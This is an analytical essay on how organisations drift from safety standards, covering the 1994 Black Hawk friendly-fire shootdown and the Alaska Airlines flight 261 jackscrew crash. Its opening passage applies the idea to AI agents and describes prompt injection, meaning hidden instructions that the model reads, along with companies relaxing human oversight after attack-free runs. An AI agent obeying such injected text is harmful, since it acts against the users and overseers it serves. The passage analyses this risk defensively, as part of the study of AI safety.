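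In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as sending emails or changing files. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the core of his argument, which is that companies treat the models' output as reliable although the models do not follow instructions consistently. Attackers can make this worse through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model will read. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies relax or drop human oversight. According to Rehberger, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

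The rule of three supports part of this. A company that has run its agent 300 times without trouble cannot exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, and at that rate an agent that runs 1,000 times a day would fail ten times a day. But popular agents run far more often, and after a million runs without trouble the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million. With that many runs, "it worked last time" is quite good evidence that random mistakes are rare, if they are mistakes someone would notice and the model and the tasks stay much the same.

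Attacks are different because a run that no attacker touched provides no evidence about security. If hostile instructions turned up in 1 run out of 10,000, a million runs would contain only 100 attempts. Even if none succeeded, the upper limit on the attackers' success rate would be 3%, and at that rate someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly get in at least once. These numbers are invented, and a real company would rarely know the number of attempts. Attackers can also learn from their failures, so past attempts may be a poor guide to the next one. Data theft can go unnoticed, which weakens the evidence further.

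So Rehberger's inference is sound for attacks but weaker for ordinary errors. The rule can't test his separate claim that organisations become less vigilant over time. Testing that would require counts of how often people reviewed an agent's actions at different dates.

Vaughan found that people at NASA followed the safety protocols, whereas Willison, like many others, describes normalization of deviance as organisations getting away with ignoring them. The closer parallel with language models may be what people expect of the technology. Shuttle engineers expected every flight to come back with some damage, so damage by itself did not alarm them. People who build on language models expect them to disobey an instruction now and then, so one more disobeyed instruction may look equally routine.

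### New staff learn the relaxed version

In Barry Turner's account of the incubation period, people start with shared beliefs about the hazards and take precautions that match them. Events that do not fit these beliefs then accumulate. People overlook or misread them until one event exposes the mismatch and the disaster begins. People revise their beliefs only afterwards. Turner noticed that organisations often dismissed warnings from outsiders, assuming that outsiders knew less, and that one well-known problem could draw attention away from another.

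A long incubation period gives people more opportunities to intervene, as Vaughan points out in *System Effects*. Her history of the booster decisions begins in 1977, nine years before the accident. But people also leave during such a period, and their replacements have no memory of the original standard. A nurse who joined the surgical team in Addis Ababa in November 2012 would have seen a dated checklist at 7 of 38 operations and could reasonably have concluded that the form was optional.

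Turnover can also hide a large loss by spreading it across many people. In another invented example, each reviewer learns how closely to read from the previous one and, over a few years in the job, lets the standard slip by a tenth. By the end of the fifth reviewer's time, reading is only 0.9⁵ = 59% as close as it was when the first reviewer started, but no reviewer has seen a decline of more than a tenth.

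New staff ought to be the best people to notice the loss of margin, because they can still compare the workplace with others. *Normalization of deviance*, an essay about software companies, describes how someone mentions an everyday practice from work and the listener's smile turns to horror. One company in the essay lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year, and the staff thought this was normal. The essay offers only anecdotes, but a company like that would keep losing the people most able to see what was odd about it, and those who stayed would be the ones who had got used to it.

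The two shuttle accidents partly fit this account. They happened 17 years apart. After the first, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible for the decision to launch, and others retired early. By the second, staff had an official term, "in-family", for anomalies within past experience, and they applied it to the foam strikes. An engineer who joined in the 1990s would have learned to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter.

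However, the budget and schedule pressures had also stayed much the same, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave them much of the blame. Vaughan wrote that no one can know how far NASA had let its reforms lapse through forgetting. A cleaner test of the newcomer effect would compare new staff who learn a check from the written standard with new staff in the same workplace who learn it from colleagues.

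## Snook's practical drift: how local practice separates from written rules

The engineers who came to accept damaged O-rings worked on the same joint and looked at the same evidence. By contrast, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and himself a victim of friendly fire, studied an accident in which several units had changed their habits separately and discovered how much they differed only when they met in the air.

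### The shootdown

In 1994 a US-led coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. US Air Force fighters patrolled the no-fly zone, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to a small coalition headquarters at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. An AWACS, a converted airliner with a large radar, flew over Turkey with controllers who tracked and directed the coalition's aircraft.

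On the morning of 14 April, two Black Hawks landed at Zakhu and then left for Irbil, a town deep in the zone, carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives. According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, they entered mountainous terrain at 10:12 and disappeared from the AWACS radar. Two F-15 fighters entered the zone at 10:20, and two minutes later the lead pilot picked up a slow, low-flying aircraft. He reported it to the AWACS twice. A controller first said he saw nothing there, then said he had a radar return, but nobody mentioned friendly helicopters. The pilots got no steady friendly reply to their electronic queries, and each flew past once. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew, and at 10:30 the fighters fired, killing all 26 people on the two helicopters.

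The fly-past could hardly have prevented the mistake. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the lead pilot passed at more than 500 miles an hour and looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. When the accident board repeated the manoeuvre, its test pilots could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each one. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "Tally two", which the leader took as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He also told investigators that he had expected Hinds because that was what his leader had called them. As with the nurses who copy each other's answers, the second check was not independent of the first.

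### What had become normal in each unit

The investigations found habits in the Army, on the AWACS and among the fighter pilots that departed from the Airspace Control Order, the coalition's rulebook for flying in the zone. Some of these habits came from higher command, so how each one arose matters for Snook's theory, which is about local practice drifting from written rules.

The order barred all aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it with radar. The helicopters flew to Zakhu almost daily and often went in first. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) that the daily schedule gave the helicopters' flying times only as "as required" because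 their plans were uncertain. The timeline that pilots carried on their knees left the helicopters out and listed the F-15s as the first aircraft of the day. Nothing in that morning's briefing, sheet of last-minute changes or two radio checks indicated to the pilots that anyone was already in the zone.

The order also gave the zone its own radio frequency, but the helicopter crews, again as a matter of policy, stayed on the one for aircraft in transit. The coalition's commander testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer jam-resistant radios. Fighter pilots had to switch to an ordinary mode to talk to aircraft without such radios, and the order's list of aircraft for which they should do this omitted Black Hawks. Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained that fighters locked radar onto their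 helicopters unacceptably often, and had argued that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios after the shootdown.

Coalition aircraft also carried a transponder, a device that answers an electronic query with a code. One of the codes differed inside and outside the zone, and the helicopters always used the outside one. According to New World Encyclopedia, they did this for almost two years without any of the many AWACS crews who could see it telling them, and the helicopter unit's own copy of the daily orders gave the wrong code. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the wrong code for the fighters' failure to get a reply. GAO disagreed. An Air Force task force had found that, at the settings the pilots said they had used, they should have received a reply whatever the code was, and the AWACS was picking up the helicopters' friendly signals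 at the time. A second, more secure mode showed a friendly reply for about a second and then stopped, which nobody has explained either. The long-standing use of the wrong code may therefore have played no part in the deaths.

On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The first had to hand each aircraft over at the border, but crews skipped this step for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think the habit probably evolved because helicopters usually stayed near the border and spent little time in the zone, so handing them over twice seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April the two Black Hawks landed at Zakhu within about six minutes of reporting their entry. Crews had no written guidance on helicopters, and they no longer seem to have agreed on whether helicopters were their job. When investigators asked who was responsible for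 tracking helicopters, the crew's senior director answered, "No one is responsible," and its commander said he did not know.

The fighter pilots also had to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who could stop an attack, but they did not. The accident board's legal adviser told GAO that such contact "may not have been common practice" by then. But about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, the director of operations had told their representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. Officials blamed poor discipline, and the coalition's commander also blamed rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. Because a senior officer had just forbidden the omission, it looks more like a violation than drift.

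### Four states and the moves between them

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook classifies an organisation's condition by how tightly its units are coupled at the time and by whether people act on the rules or on what the immediate task requires.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People act on the rule | Engineered | Designed |
| People act on the local task | Applied | Failed |

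An organisation starts as designed. Planners imagine the worst case, in which every unit depends on all the others, and write rules to keep everyone safe in it. In northern Iraq the rules required a search before anyone entered, one radio frequency and set of codes inside the zone, and an officer who had to hear about every intercept.

Once the work begins, the organisation is in the engineered state. People follow the rules, but on most days the units have little to do with one another, and rules written for the worst case seem excessive. A controller who hands over a helicopter minutes before it lands does extra work and sees no benefit.

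People then adjust the rules to fit the work, and the organisation moves into the applied state. This move is practical drift. The applied state can last for years because the new habits work better on ordinary days, and loose coupling keeps one unit's changes from affecting another. In its first three years the operation in Iraq included about 1,400 helicopter flights without a shootdown. By the rule of three, that record would rule out rates above roughly 1 in 470 flights, but it gives almost no information about the few flights on which a helicopter was deep in the zone when the first fighters arrived.

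The organisation enters the failed state when events suddenly tie the units together while each is still acting on its own habits. Sources disagree on how unusual the helicopters' flight on 14 April was. Leveson and colleagues write that the helicopters stayed longer and went deeper into the zone than normal. *Engineering a Safer World* says that they had frequently flown that far during the previous three years. If so, the deep flight tied the units together only in combination with the fighters' arrival, mountains that hid the helicopters, and an AWACS crew on its first day working together.

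After an accident, planners return the organisation to the designed state by redesigning it. They have just seen the worst case, so they write more and tighter rules for it. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders changed the rules of engagement, added helicopter flight times to the daily orders and further defined the AWACS's responsibilities. Helicopter crews now had to keep to a published route and timetable and confirm radio contact with the AWACS at least every 20 minutes. If they could not make contact, they had to climb until they could, although they normally flew low to hide from Iraqi radar. In the theory, tighter rules are more burdensome on quiet days, and practice can later drift further from them.

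Finding out whether this happened in Iraq would take a record of how closely crews followed the new rules in the following years. Some of the changes were also less prone to drift than others. The Army put compatible radios in the helicopters and painted white recognition strips on their rotor blades. The strips needed no daily effort from the crews, whereas a call every 20 minutes did.

### Why the mismatch stays hidden

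The theory's central claim is that people expect other units to follow the written rules even when they skip steps themselves. A controller knows which steps he leaves out but not which ones the fighter squadron leaves out, so he still expects the squadron to follow the rulebook. As long as the units rarely meet, nothing corrects him. Testimony collected in *Engineering a Safer World* shows how many such expectations were wrong at the same time.

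| Who | What they expected | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-15 pilots | No friendly aircraft would enter before their search | An exception allowed the helicopters in first |
| F-15 pilots | The AWACS would warn them of friendly aircraft | The crew did not treat helicopters as clearly its job |
| Black Hawk crews | The AWACS was following their route | The controller thought they were near the border and did not know which town their code name for Irbil meant |
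| Airborne Command Element | Pilots would ask him before attacking | The pilots never contacted him |

Every expectation in the middle column was reasonable for someone who had read the rules or knew the usual procedure. So, according to the theory, following the rules in one unit does not protect against drift in another, because a unit that followed the rulebook strictly would still have assumed that everyone else did too.

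The number of possible mismatches grows faster than the number of units. Among five units, each has expectations of the other four, which makes 20 in total (an illustration, not a count from Iraq). If one unit changes its practice, up to four of these expectations become false. Those expectations are held by the other units, so the unit that made the change notices only that its own work has become easier.

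The drift Snook describes may happen without any meeting where someone has to defend the new practice, because no single unit can see all of it. The normalization of deviance at NASA, by contrast, went through formal reviews.

Snook concluded from this that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict, and he called the shootdown a normal accident in a highly reliable organization. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that arises from interactions among the parts of a complex system. The term fits the controllers better than the fighter pilots. Operation officials told GAO that they had held a safety meeting about six weeks before the shootdown because there had been so many lapses of flight discipline, including close calls in mid-air. They also saw no reason for haste, because the helicopters were slow, posed no threat and were flying away from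 the zone's protected area. The mission director estimated that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone.

### Drifting or sailing

Snook asks whether "drift" is the right word, or whether people are sailing, which means choosing their course. Much of what happened in Iraq was deliberate. Controllers had a reason for not handing over helicopters, and commanders had a reason for leaving them on the transit frequency, but nobody chose the arrangement that resulted. Using the wrong transponder code was closer to drift, because the helicopter crews did not know that the zone had a separate code.

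The remedy depends on whether people drifted from the rule or steered away from it. If they drifted through inattention, it makes sense to remind them of the rule, retrain them and supervise them more closely. If they steered away for a reason, a reminder leaves that reason in place, and they will probably do it again. It would help more to remove the reason, for example by writing a workable procedure for short helicopter flights, or to tell each unit what the others now do.

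Whether people chose a practice or drifted into it also affects how early someone could find the problem. People who chose a practice can usually describe it. Black Hawk pilots told GAO which code they used, and the AWACS crew could say that it did not hand over helicopters. An interviewer who asked each unit the same questions in March 1994 and compared the answers could have found several of the mismatches. Drift is harder to find by asking, because the people involved think they are following the rules, so someone has to observe the work.

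### Leveson's alternative: missing feedback

Leveson starts from control instead of drift. In her model, each level of an organisation must enforce limits on the level below, such as "do not fire on friendly aircraft". As in Rasmussen and Svedung's feedback loop, a level can do this only if it knows what the level below is doing. An accident means the controls did not enforce the limits, and the analyst works up the hierarchy to find out why they failed.

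Leveson and colleagues agree with much of Snook's account, and they describe the missing handovers as a migration toward more efficient practice, in words close to Rasmussen's. But they object to his explanation of the missing handover on 14 April. A console had failed, so the controller for aircraft in transit had moved away from his usual seat beside the controller for the zone, and Snook argued that this broke their communication. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the two controllers sat together, and that the transit controller did not know where the helicopters were anyway. In New World Encyclopedia's account, which complicates both explanations, the zone controller was listening to both frequencies, had seen the helicopters on his screen before they disappeared, and thought they had landed. If that is right, he had much of the information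 but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Snook and Leveson differ more over why the mismatches lasted three years. Snook says loose coupling hid them. Leveson says people adapt everywhere, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the accident, and she adds that nobody higher up checked the adaptations. The commander did try to see for himself, often flying as a passenger on the Black Hawks, where the AWACS seemed to him to be monitoring the flights well. He also flew F-16s, and when he saw the helicopters' schedules at F-16 briefings, he assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low, and the F-15 squadron had not. There was no formal audit to correct the commander's impression.

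Other links had been missing since September 1991, when a reorganisation removed the person who coordinated the Army and Air Force sides and nobody took over the job. The helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

The planners had even foreseen that training in the United States would fall behind practice in Iraq, so they stationed instructors in Turkey to fly with each new AWACS crew on its first mission. On 14 April one instructor was taking a break in the galley and another was asleep. They might have answered questions about helicopters if they had been present, but their task was to explain how crews actually did things. That would teach newcomers the same habits as everyone else on the AWACS, including not handing over helicopters.

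If every crew had followed its own instructions exactly, the helicopters would still have entered first, under their exception, and stayed on the transit frequency. They would also have used the wrong code, if the encyclopedia's account of their orders is right. The fighters would have kept their radios in the jam-resistant mode, because the list of aircraft that needed the ordinary mode left out Black Hawks. Perfect compliance would have left these mismatches in place, because the instructions themselves had become inconsistent with one another. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

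If the fighter pilots had followed the rules and called the Airborne Command Element, the attack would have slowed, though GAO thought it was difficult to predict whether the call would have changed the outcome. The officer in that role believed that the helicopters had landed, and he testified that he could not read the symbols on his radar screen. A warning from the AWACS controllers, which the rules also required, would very probably have saved the helicopters. But the accident board found that AWACS crews normally did pass on what helicopter crews told them, so the controllers' silence that day may have been a new crew's failure rather than an accepted habit.

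Leveson's reading therefore explains more of this accident. It covers the official exceptions, the incompatible radios and the job that nobody took over, none of which is a case of local practice departing from a written rule. Snook's theory better explains why sensible people inside each unit saw nothing wrong. It also makes the more specific prediction that units which rarely meet will diverge most and fail when they suddenly have to act together. Leveson's model is harder to disprove, because almost any organisation lacks some feedback, and an analyst will find the gap after an accident. To show that the missing feedback caused the shootdown, one would have to compare Iraq with similar operations that had the same gaps but no shootdown.

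## Dekker's drift into failure, and how far drift theory has been tested

Managers at Alaska Airlines changed the rules themselves, unlike the separate units in Iraq, which moved away from common rules. Between 1985 and 1996 the airline lengthened the intervals at which mechanics greased and inspected one part in the tail of its MD-80 jets, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted the changes. On 31 January 2000 that part failed on flight 261, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The psychologist Sidney Dekker used the accident to explain what he calls drift into failure.

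### What Dekker adds

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes operations moving slowly toward the edge of their safety envelope under pressure from scarcity and competition. Much of the theory comes from earlier work by Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook, and like them he thinks the people involved are doing normal work.

Dekker explains more fully why saving money tends to take priority over safety. Managers soon learn whether a decision saved time or money, but they can rarely find out how much safety they gave up for it. He calls this a feedback imbalance. If the flight lands, the decision looks safe. An airline that greases a part half as often can count the saved hours within a month, while any extra wear may take years to matter.

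Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, names five features of drift. Two of them, scarcity and small steps, are themes of Rasmussen and Vaughan. The third is "unruly" technology, which does not behave as its designers predicted, and the fourth is sensitivity to initial conditions, so that a minor early choice can have large effects much later. The fifth, his most distinctive claim, is that the bodies meant to control risk contribute to the drift. Regulators, manufacturers and committees issue the approvals and guidance that make a new practice official. They are also short of money and staff, and the many rules and opinions they produce can make it harder to see how the organisation actually works.

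Dekker also doubts that incident reports give much warning in very safe industries. Staff report what seems abnormal, and after years of drift the changed practice seems normal. He quotes the safety researcher René Amalberti, who argued in 2001 that accidents in very safe systems usually happen without any serious breakdown or error, through combinations of factors, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone.

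### How the intervals at Alaska Airlines grew

The part was a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The nut is softer than the screw, so nearly all the wear occurs in the nut's threads, and grease slows it. Mechanics measure the wear with an end play check, loading the tail with a special tool and reading how far the screw moves inside the nut. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inch of end play, and mechanics must replace it if the end play exceeds 0.040 inch.

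Airlines bundle such jobs into packages. At Alaska, A checks were the most frequent, B checks were less frequent, and C checks were the heaviest. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) traced the intervals through the airline's maintenance records. The table gives all intervals in flight hours.

| Date | Greasing | End play check | What the airline changed |
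| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 | (start of the NTSB's chronology) |
| March 1987 | 500 | 5,000 | Greasing at every B check instead of every second one; B checks now 500 hours apart |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 | No more B checks; greasing at every eighth A check; C checks every 13 months |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 | A checks 150 hours apart instead of 125 |
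| December 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 | A checks 200 hours apart |
| April 1996 | 1,600 | about 9,550 | C checks every 15 months |
| July 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 | Greasing every 8 months, with no limit in flight hours |

In 1991 and 1994, greasing remained scheduled for every eighth A check, and the interval grew only because the A checks moved further apart. The NTSB could not determine what justification, if any, the airline had offered for these two increases or for the doubling in 1988.

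To support the April 1996 extension, the airline reviewed the defects that mechanics had written up during C checks on five aircraft from a fleet of a little over 40. It sent the results to the FAA, which approved the extension about a month later. As a result of the review, the airline kept two greasing jobs, on wing doors and elevator hinges, at shorter intervals, but it did not consider the end play check separately. The defect reports would have shown little about the jackscrew anyway, because mechanics did not have to record a reading within the limit. A nut's end play could grow from 0.010 to 0.039 inch without appearing in the data.

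The airline justified the July 1996 step by citing the manufacturer, which had just extended its own recommendation to 3,600 hours or 15 months, whichever came first. The group that wrote this recommendation had not considered the manufacturer's earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. The group reviewed greasing only as part of the larger C-check package. Its chairman, an FAA official, testified that reliability data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval. The manufacturer's guidance therefore rested partly on the airlines' experience, the airline cited that guidance, and the FAA inspector accepted the citation, so the three approvals were hardly more independent than the nurses' double checks.

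A change of grease in 1997 shows how little the FAA's oversight could involve. The airline notified the FAA, as required. The inspector responsible explained that such a change stood unless the FAA objected in writing, and added, "I don't know that anybody caught that." Laboratory tests later ruled out any role for the new grease in the accident.

### What the longer intervals cost

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) to the FAA attributes the failure of the nut's threads on flight 261 to wear caused by insufficient lubrication. It lists the two longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and the lack of any backup for the nut as contributing factors. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads.

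An eight-month interval was long enough if mechanics did the job properly. The NTSB pointed out that the airline's whole MD-80 fleet would otherwise have shown excessive wear, and it didn't. But the longer interval reduced the margin for a missed or careless job. In laboratory tests the nut's metal wore roughly ten times as fast without grease, and the normal rate was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the grease lasts exactly until the next job is due and that the nut then runs dry. The nut would lose about 0.005 inch of thread for each missed job at the 500-hour interval of 1987, and about 0.026 inch at the 2,550-hour interval of 1996. A new nut can lose roughly 0.033 inch before it reaches the limit, so it could go through six missed jobs in a row on the 1987 schedule, but only one on the 1996 schedule.

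There were probably several. The mechanic who last greased the accident aircraft thought the task took about an hour, while Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours. He worked outdoors at night in the basket of a lift truck, wearing a headlamp. When investigators asked how he knew when to stop pumping, he answered, "I don't." The average wear after the last inspection was 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, about the rate expected of a nut that ran dry for most of that time.

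That last inspection, in September 1997, is a good test of Dekker's claim that the decisions made sense at the time. An inspector and a mechanic measured the gap at 0.040 inch, exactly on the limit, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later another shift measured 0.033 inch, five times in a row, and cancelled the replacement. The aircraft had by then flown 17,699 hours. If the gap was 0.007 inch when new, as the NTSB assumed for other nuts, this one had worn at about 0.0015 inch per 1,000 hours, close to the average of 0.0013 that MD-80 operators had reported in 1991. At that rate the gap would have reached about 0.047 inch by the next check, over the limit but far from the 0.133 inch the NTSB assumed at failure. On these figures the release was a modest risk, though the first inspector had argued against it because the next check was more than two years away. The true gap may also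 have been larger than measured. By the NTSB's account the airline had made its only measuring tool in-house, and similar home-made tools gave readings up to 0.005 inch too low.

### Is the drift only visible from the wreck?

Anyone who starts from a broken part and works backwards will find a series of decisions that leads to it. Dekker concedes that such a slide is "easy to see and depict in retrospect". When the airline moved its A and C checks further apart, it also lengthened the intervals for many other jobs. Nobody has written the history of those changes, presumably because no accident followed.

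Some warnings were available, however. In 1967 six jackscrew assemblies on the related DC-9 had worn six to seven times faster than predicted, and in 1984 two operators had to replace three assemblies early, two of which had dry grease. After another early failure in 1990, the manufacturer surveyed its customers, and in September 1991 it sent a letter repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours. Alaska's maintenance department received the letter. The airline was already greasing only every 1,200 hours, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600. Someone who had both figures in 1991 could have seen the gap without knowing about any crash.

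These early failures also count against Dekker's view that incidents do not precede accidents in very safe industries. They were reported, and they involved the same kind of part and the same cause.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of accidents, defends hindsight more generally. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) replies to Dekker's attack on James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes and an accident as what happens when every slice fails. Dekker had argued that retrospective analysis of accidents is of doubtful value because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that Dekker confuses sufficient causes, which make an outcome inevitable, with necessary causes, without which the accident would not have happened. Investigators can almost never find a sufficient cause. They look for necessary causes, which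 they can remove without having to predict anything. Hindsight biases people who are allocating blame, he says, but it is an advantage for prevention.

His essay is about Reason's model and does not discuss drift, but its argument helps Dekker's theory more than Dekker's own position does. Dekker's main example, his account of flight 261, is itself a retrospective analysis, so it would be worthless if such analyses were.

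Hopkins's test can also be applied to the dates. Before April 1996 the airline did an end play check every 26 months, so the next one on this aircraft would have fallen around the end of November 1999. The new 30-month interval moved it to about the end of March 2000, and the aircraft crashed on 31 January. The manufacturer's recommended limit of 7,200 hours or 30 months, whichever came first, would also have brought the check forward, because 7,200 hours took about 23 months at the rate the airline flew its aircraft. A check at either point would very probably have found a nut worn far beyond the limit. The 1996 extension was therefore very probably a necessary cause of this crash (the calculation is mine, from the NTSB's dates). Estimating how often such extensions end in a crash would also require evidence from airlines that did not have a crash.

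### Those who drifted and did not crash

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies have drifted, and that every company, drifted or not, has a 0.5% chance of a serious accident in a given period. On average, there will be three accidents at companies that have drifted and two at companies that have not. A researcher who studies only accidents will find drift in 60% of them, even though drift does not affect the risk in this example.

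The jackscrew case has a comparison group, because airlines inspected their aircraft after the crash. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) listed reportable problems on six of Alaska's 34 aircraft and none of US Airways' 62. The newspaper gave Alaska's lubrication interval as 2,500 hours, and US Airways used the same interval. If the six problems were distributed at random among the 96 aircraft, the chance that all six would be at Alaska is about 1 in 700.

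This suggests that something at Alaska besides the interval was at fault, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a nut can fail the inspection simply from age. The NTSB later counted only three Alaska nuts that had worn abnormally fast, including the one on the accident aircraft. If the remaining aircraft had two problems instead of six, the probability that both would be at Alaska by chance is about one in eight. The NTSB did find evidence that the greasing was poor, however. About 40% of the other fittings on the same task card as the accident jackscrew held dry or partly dry grease. The two other abnormally worn nuts had both had their second-to-last greasing at the same San Francisco base as the accident aircraft, and the mechanic who greased the accident aircraft there had also greased one of them.

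The manufacturer's 1991 survey is useful because it predates the accident by more than eight years. Ten airlines flying the DC-9 greased every 1,329 hours on average, more than twice the recommended 600, and reported wear of 0.0011 inch per 1,000 hours. Eleven flying the MD-80 greased every 804 hours on average and reported wear of 0.0013 inch. The DC-9 airlines therefore had normal wear despite greasing much less often than recommended. The survey compares two different aircraft types and gives only averages, which may hide high wear at individual airlines. It is still one of the few sources here on organisations that departed far from the advice without obvious harm.

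In answer to cases like these, Dekker writes that drift does not make failure inevitable, and that "Empirical success, in other words, is not proof of safety." An airline with a thinner margin may have avoided an accident because of factors it did not control. That is right, and by the rule of three the same caution applies to any short record. But an airline that drifts for decades without harm fits the theory as well as one that crashes. For the theory to be informative, we would need to know how much more often drifting airlines crash than others, and neither the survey nor the post-crash inspections can show that.

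### What exactly drifts

In his 2013 chapter, Dekker applies the theory to the financial crisis as well as to aircraft. His example is the Gaussian copula, an equation that estimated how likely two groups of debts were to default together. Banks adopted it because other banks had, and came to rely on it instead of examining the debts themselves. This may be a good account of the crisis, but Dekker identifies no standard whose erosion could have been tracked. When "drift" covers both a change in a maintenance interval and a change in how a whole market judges risk, it is hard to say what would count as an absence of drift.

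Drift is much easier to measure in the case of Flight 261, because the maintenance intervals are numbers. Even here, the size of the drift depends on which interval is taken as the starting point.

| Starting point | Greasing interval (hours) | The final 2,550 hours is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certification document, 1964 | 300–350 | 7 to 8.5 times as long |
| Manufacturer's first maintenance plan | 600–900 | 3 to 4 times as long |
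| Alaska Airlines, 1985 | 700 | 3.6 times as long |
| Alaska Airlines, 1987 | 500 | 5 times as long |
| Manufacturer's plan, 1996 | 3,600 | about 30% shorter |

Dekker says the lubrication interval grew by almost an order of magnitude from 300 hours, but the manufacturer never put that figure into the maintenance plans it gave to airlines. He also says the interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, but the airline's records show that it fell from 700 to 500 that year. For the end play check, he starts from 2,500 hours, which was the spacing of C checks, and has the interval almost quadrupling. The NTSB's chronology starts with a check every 5,000 hours, so on its figures the interval roughly doubled.

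The steps weren't very small either. After 1987 the greasing interval grew by 100%, 20%, 33% and 59%. The airline's own maintenance programme, which the FAA authorised in 1995, required FAA approval for many extensions of more than 10%, and the two steps in 1996 were well above 10%. The theory therefore has to explain why such large steps looked acceptable to the people who approved them. Dekker's fifth feature explains this better than his emphasis on small steps does, because each approval relied on somebody else's.

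Drift can still be measured. An analyst can fix the baseline in advance and follow one well-defined practice, ideally together with a measure of margin. In this case, the gap in the nut, measured in thousandths of an inch and recorded at every check, could have served as that measure, but Dekker notes that neither the airline nor the manufacturer kept track of the readings. He wants models that describe the process of erosion rather than list the safeguards that failed. The simulation of Rasmussen's model is a step in that direction, though it contains no measurements from a real workplace.

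### Whether drift lets people off

The NTSB found that the FAA had repeatedly let Alaska Airlines cut back greasing and inspections without good reason before the crash of Flight 261, and that the FAA's surveillance had been deficient for at least several years, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). When the board announced its findings, acting chairwoman Carol Carmody said the FAA had "failed miserably" in this case, and families of the victims applauded. Dekker describes the same events as normal people doing normal work, which can sound like an excuse.

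Dekker (2014), in *Employees A Problem to Control or Solution to Harness?*, advises managers to ask what is responsible for a safety problem before asking who is, because the people at the end of the line may have inherited trouble that began elsewhere. In his earlier paper, he accepts that listing faults is useful because it gives people something to fix, but objects that a list does not explain why nobody saw the faults at the time. For example, disciplining the mechanic on the lift truck would have left the next mechanic with the same darkness, small access panels and eight-month interval.

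Explaining a decision does not excuse the organisation that made it, however. An airline that doubles an interval should be able to justify it, but the NTSB could not establish a reason for three of the four extensions of the greasing interval. Dekker calls every decision in the sequence locally rational. For those three extensions this is an assumption, because nobody knows the reasoning. The airline also broke its own rules in 1997, when it changed the grease without the required signatures. Two successive directors of engineering could not explain how this happened. Treating the change as part of a general drift would obscure the failure to follow a procedure.

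Dekker suggested in 2014 that when managers find a gap between the rule and the work, they should see it as workers completing an imperfect procedure, not as a violation. That often suits cases like the children's wards where nurses prepared medicines outside the cramped utility room, but it would have been bad advice about the jackscrew. Boeing's manual told mechanics to force grease in until all the old grease came out, which is how a mechanic learns that the passage isn't blocked. Anyone who had asked what the missing three hours of work were for would have treated the gap as a hazard. Drift theory describes as a danger the same gap that Dekker's advice describes as an adaptation, and managers can tell which it is only if they know the task.

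### Evidence from before an accident

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, the safety consultant M. D. Cooper (2020) criticises a group of approaches he calls "New-View", which includes Dekker's Safety Differently and Hollnagel's Safety-II. He calls their main tenets "a collection of untested propositions" and says that no peer-reviewed study shows whether any of them is valid or reduces injuries. He argues that if Safety Differently is a mental model of how organisations work, it should yield testable hypotheses. Cooper labels his article a position paper and mainly targets the programmes that companies buy, so he does not directly refute drift as an explanation of accidents. Hopkins is also sceptical of the wider field. In the abstract of *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins calls normal accident theory, the theory of high reliability organisations and resilience engineering problematic, although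 all three are among the field's most widely cited ideas.

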